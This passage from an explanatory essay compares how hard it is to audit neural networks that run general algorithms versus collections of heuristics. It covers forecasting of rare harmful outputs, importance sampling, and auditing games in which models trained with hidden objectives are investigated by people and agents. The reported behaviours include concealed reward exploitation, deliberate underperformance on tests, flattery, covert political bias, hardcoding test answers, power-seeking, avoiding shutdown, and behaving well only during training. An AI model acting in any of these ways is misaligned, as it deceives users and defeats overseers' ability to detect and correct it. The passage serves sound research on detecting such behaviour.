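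An auditor may not need to examine every combination either. If the right answer leads by 5 points and no single rule's failure can reduce the lead by more than 1, the answer stays correct when up to four rules fail. This shortcut works only if the rules contribute separately. In Llama3-8B, some neurons supply information to later ones, so one failure could change several contributions. The number of combinations is therefore a weak argument by itself, but it is stronger if the rules interact and have unrelated exceptions, because testing one combination then reveals little about the others.

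If a network uses a general algorithm, an auditor can learn how it behaves on many inputs at once, as with the carry limit in the one-layer addition network. But this works only for failures that the description of the algorithm covers. Describing the maze networks' algorithm as dead-end filling did not reveal that they would fail when the start had several open neighbours.

### Forecasting from tests without failures

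Tests can provide more information than a count of successes and failures. Because a language model's answers vary, a question that gets a harmless answer in one test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each question in a small test and used the results to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

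The method converts the ten highest probabilities in the small test to a suitable scale and fits a line to them. It assumes that −log *p*, where *p* is the worst question's probability of a harmful answer, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if *p* is 0.0045 per cent for the worst question in a hundred and 0.67 per cent for the worst in a thousand, −log *p* falls from 10 to 5 (using natural logarithms), so it halves with each tenfold increase.

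| Number of questions | −log *p* for the worst question | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

The researchers tested the method on attempts to get versions of Anthropic's Claude to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than collecting many answers to each question. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities underestimated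 it 72 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, researchers gave a model different general instructions and measured how likely it was to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most to an auditor, where no instruction in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not.

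Small probabilities can also add up across many questions. If 10,000 questions each have a 0.03 per cent chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95 per cent.

The method's main limitation is that the test questions must come from the same source as the questions the model gets in use. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they checked forecasts only for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test. The method should work best when the probability of failure rises gradually from ordinary questions to risky ones. This could happen in a heuristic ensemble as more rules fail or support the wrong answer. If a mechanism switches abruptly when a particular signal appears, questions without that signal might give no warning. The experiments don't identify the models' mechanisms, so both expectations are untested.

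### Estimating outputs rarer than one in 100,000

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in three small transformers. They chose tokens that a network outputs on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the network, too few to expect even one occurrence. To check the estimates, they ran each network more than 4 billion times on each kind of input.

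Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which uses test inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for how much more often those inputs appear in the test than in normal use. Suppose a network produces a harmful output whenever a certain word appears, and the word occurs in one input in a million. A tester can put the word in half of the test inputs, which makes it 500,000 times more common. Half of the tests then produce the harmful output, and each counts as 1/500,000 of an occurrence. The estimated probability of the harmful output is therefore 0.5/500,000, or one in a million.

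In practice, the tester doesn't know the word. Wu and Hilton searched for useful inputs by calculating how changing each token would affect the logit of the rare output. Treating the tokens separately worked better on the smaller networks, while accounting for interactions between them worked better on the larger ones.

The other approach estimates the probability of the rare output without needing to produce it. It records the network's final internal values on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the rare output. The best version did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

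This second approach assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, so the estimate can be biased. Any attempt to predict joint failures in a heuristic ensemble has the same problem. Two rules that each fail on 1 per cent of inputs will fail together on one input in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but on as many as one in 100 if the same inputs cause both failures.

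Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to look for a model that behaves well only when it classifies its situation as training. An auditor would define a distribution of test inputs that gives some probability, however small, to anything the model might encounter in use, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on those inputs. Searching for examples of catastrophic behavior may fail if the signal that triggers it is one nobody can guess, which is one reason Wu and Hilton want methods that don't depend on finding an example. Their experiments were much simpler, with independently chosen input tokens and single-token outputs.

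Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate probabilities without running any inputs through the network. They start with a statistical summary of all the inputs, such as the average of each value and how the values vary together, and work out how each layer changes it. In one experiment, the calculation took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30 per cent when estimating the probabilities of events 100 times too rare to expect in a sample of that size.

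But these networks had random weights. Training gives the weights structure that the method ignores, and the researchers leave trained networks as an open problem. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Even a trained network with 432 weights is hard to analyze, which suggests that this goal is a long way off.

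### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can study the last step of an audit by training a model to have a secret objective and asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in how its training scored its answers and had learned to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 study, teams that could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

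*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that found the hidden objective in the test by Marks and colleagues, which human teams can't repeat once they know the answer. In one example, the agent examined a model's internals, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. A systematic tendency can be easy to verify once an auditor suspects it.

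Sheshadri and colleagues extended this work to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on examples of the behaviour and half on invented documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and an investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

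| What the agent could do besides chat with the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Choose the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Change the model's internal values to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found them just by chatting. It rarely discovered that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

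Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Tools that examine or change a model's internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points in the hardest. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, one tool detected features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

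These results show that an auditor can miss a hidden objective even when it knows there is something to find. They may understate the difficulty, because narrow training of this kind can leave unusually readable traces. But the agent was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might do better. Nobody has established whether general procedures or many partial rules produce the 14 behaviours, so the experiments can't show which kind of mechanism makes a hidden objective harder to find.

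### The case for each answer

Heuristic ensembles are arguably harder to audit because an auditor learns less from each discovery. Finding one exception doesn't help find the next, and a complete description of the rules may be nearly as long as a list of the network's outputs. Proofs about the network's behavior would either be long or guarantee little, and tests would miss rare combinations of rules.

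The opposing argument is that the most important faults in a heuristic ensemble will tend to show up in a large enough sample. If a network fails at random on 0.1 per cent of uses, 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure, and a million uses will produce about 1,000 failures. A network that consistently pursues a wrong goal may pass all 3,000 tests because the wrong goal and the intended one lead to the same actions in each test. If conditions then change so that the goals conflict, the network could fail in all million uses.

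This second argument is more about goals than about general algorithms. Column addition has no goal, and a few simple rules may explain why the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong one. The argument is strongest for networks that search for ways to achieve an objective, and it depends on the tests missing the inputs on which the intended and learned goals conflict.

Which kind is harder to audit depends on how much of the mechanism the auditor can read. If the auditor can read it, a general algorithm is easier to audit, because its description applies to many untested inputs. If the auditor has only test results, a heuristic ensemble will probably produce more surprises, but a general algorithm that consistently pursues the wrong goal could do more damage without any earlier warning. Auditors of large language models are usually much closer to having only test results.

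| Audit step | General algorithm | Heuristic ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the mechanism | Shown in small networks, for tasks such as modular addition and finding the largest number | Shown in part: researchers found many rules in Llama3-8B, but with unlisted exceptions |
| Check that the weights follow it | Shown for one task: a short proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, but noise weakens shorter proofs | Only argued: proofs would be longer or weaker because each exception needs its own check |
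| Find where it stops holding | Shown for carries in a small addition network, but the algorithm did not predict the maze failure | Shown for one model: counting rules did not predict errors. Only argued: sampling will find the common faults |
| Check what the network aims at | Shown: agents can pursue a wrong goal after succeeding in training, by mechanisms that may not be general. Only argued: a search would make the damage worse | Shown in one maze agent, if its competing influences count as an ensemble: no single goal predicts where it goes. Only argued: such failures do less damage |
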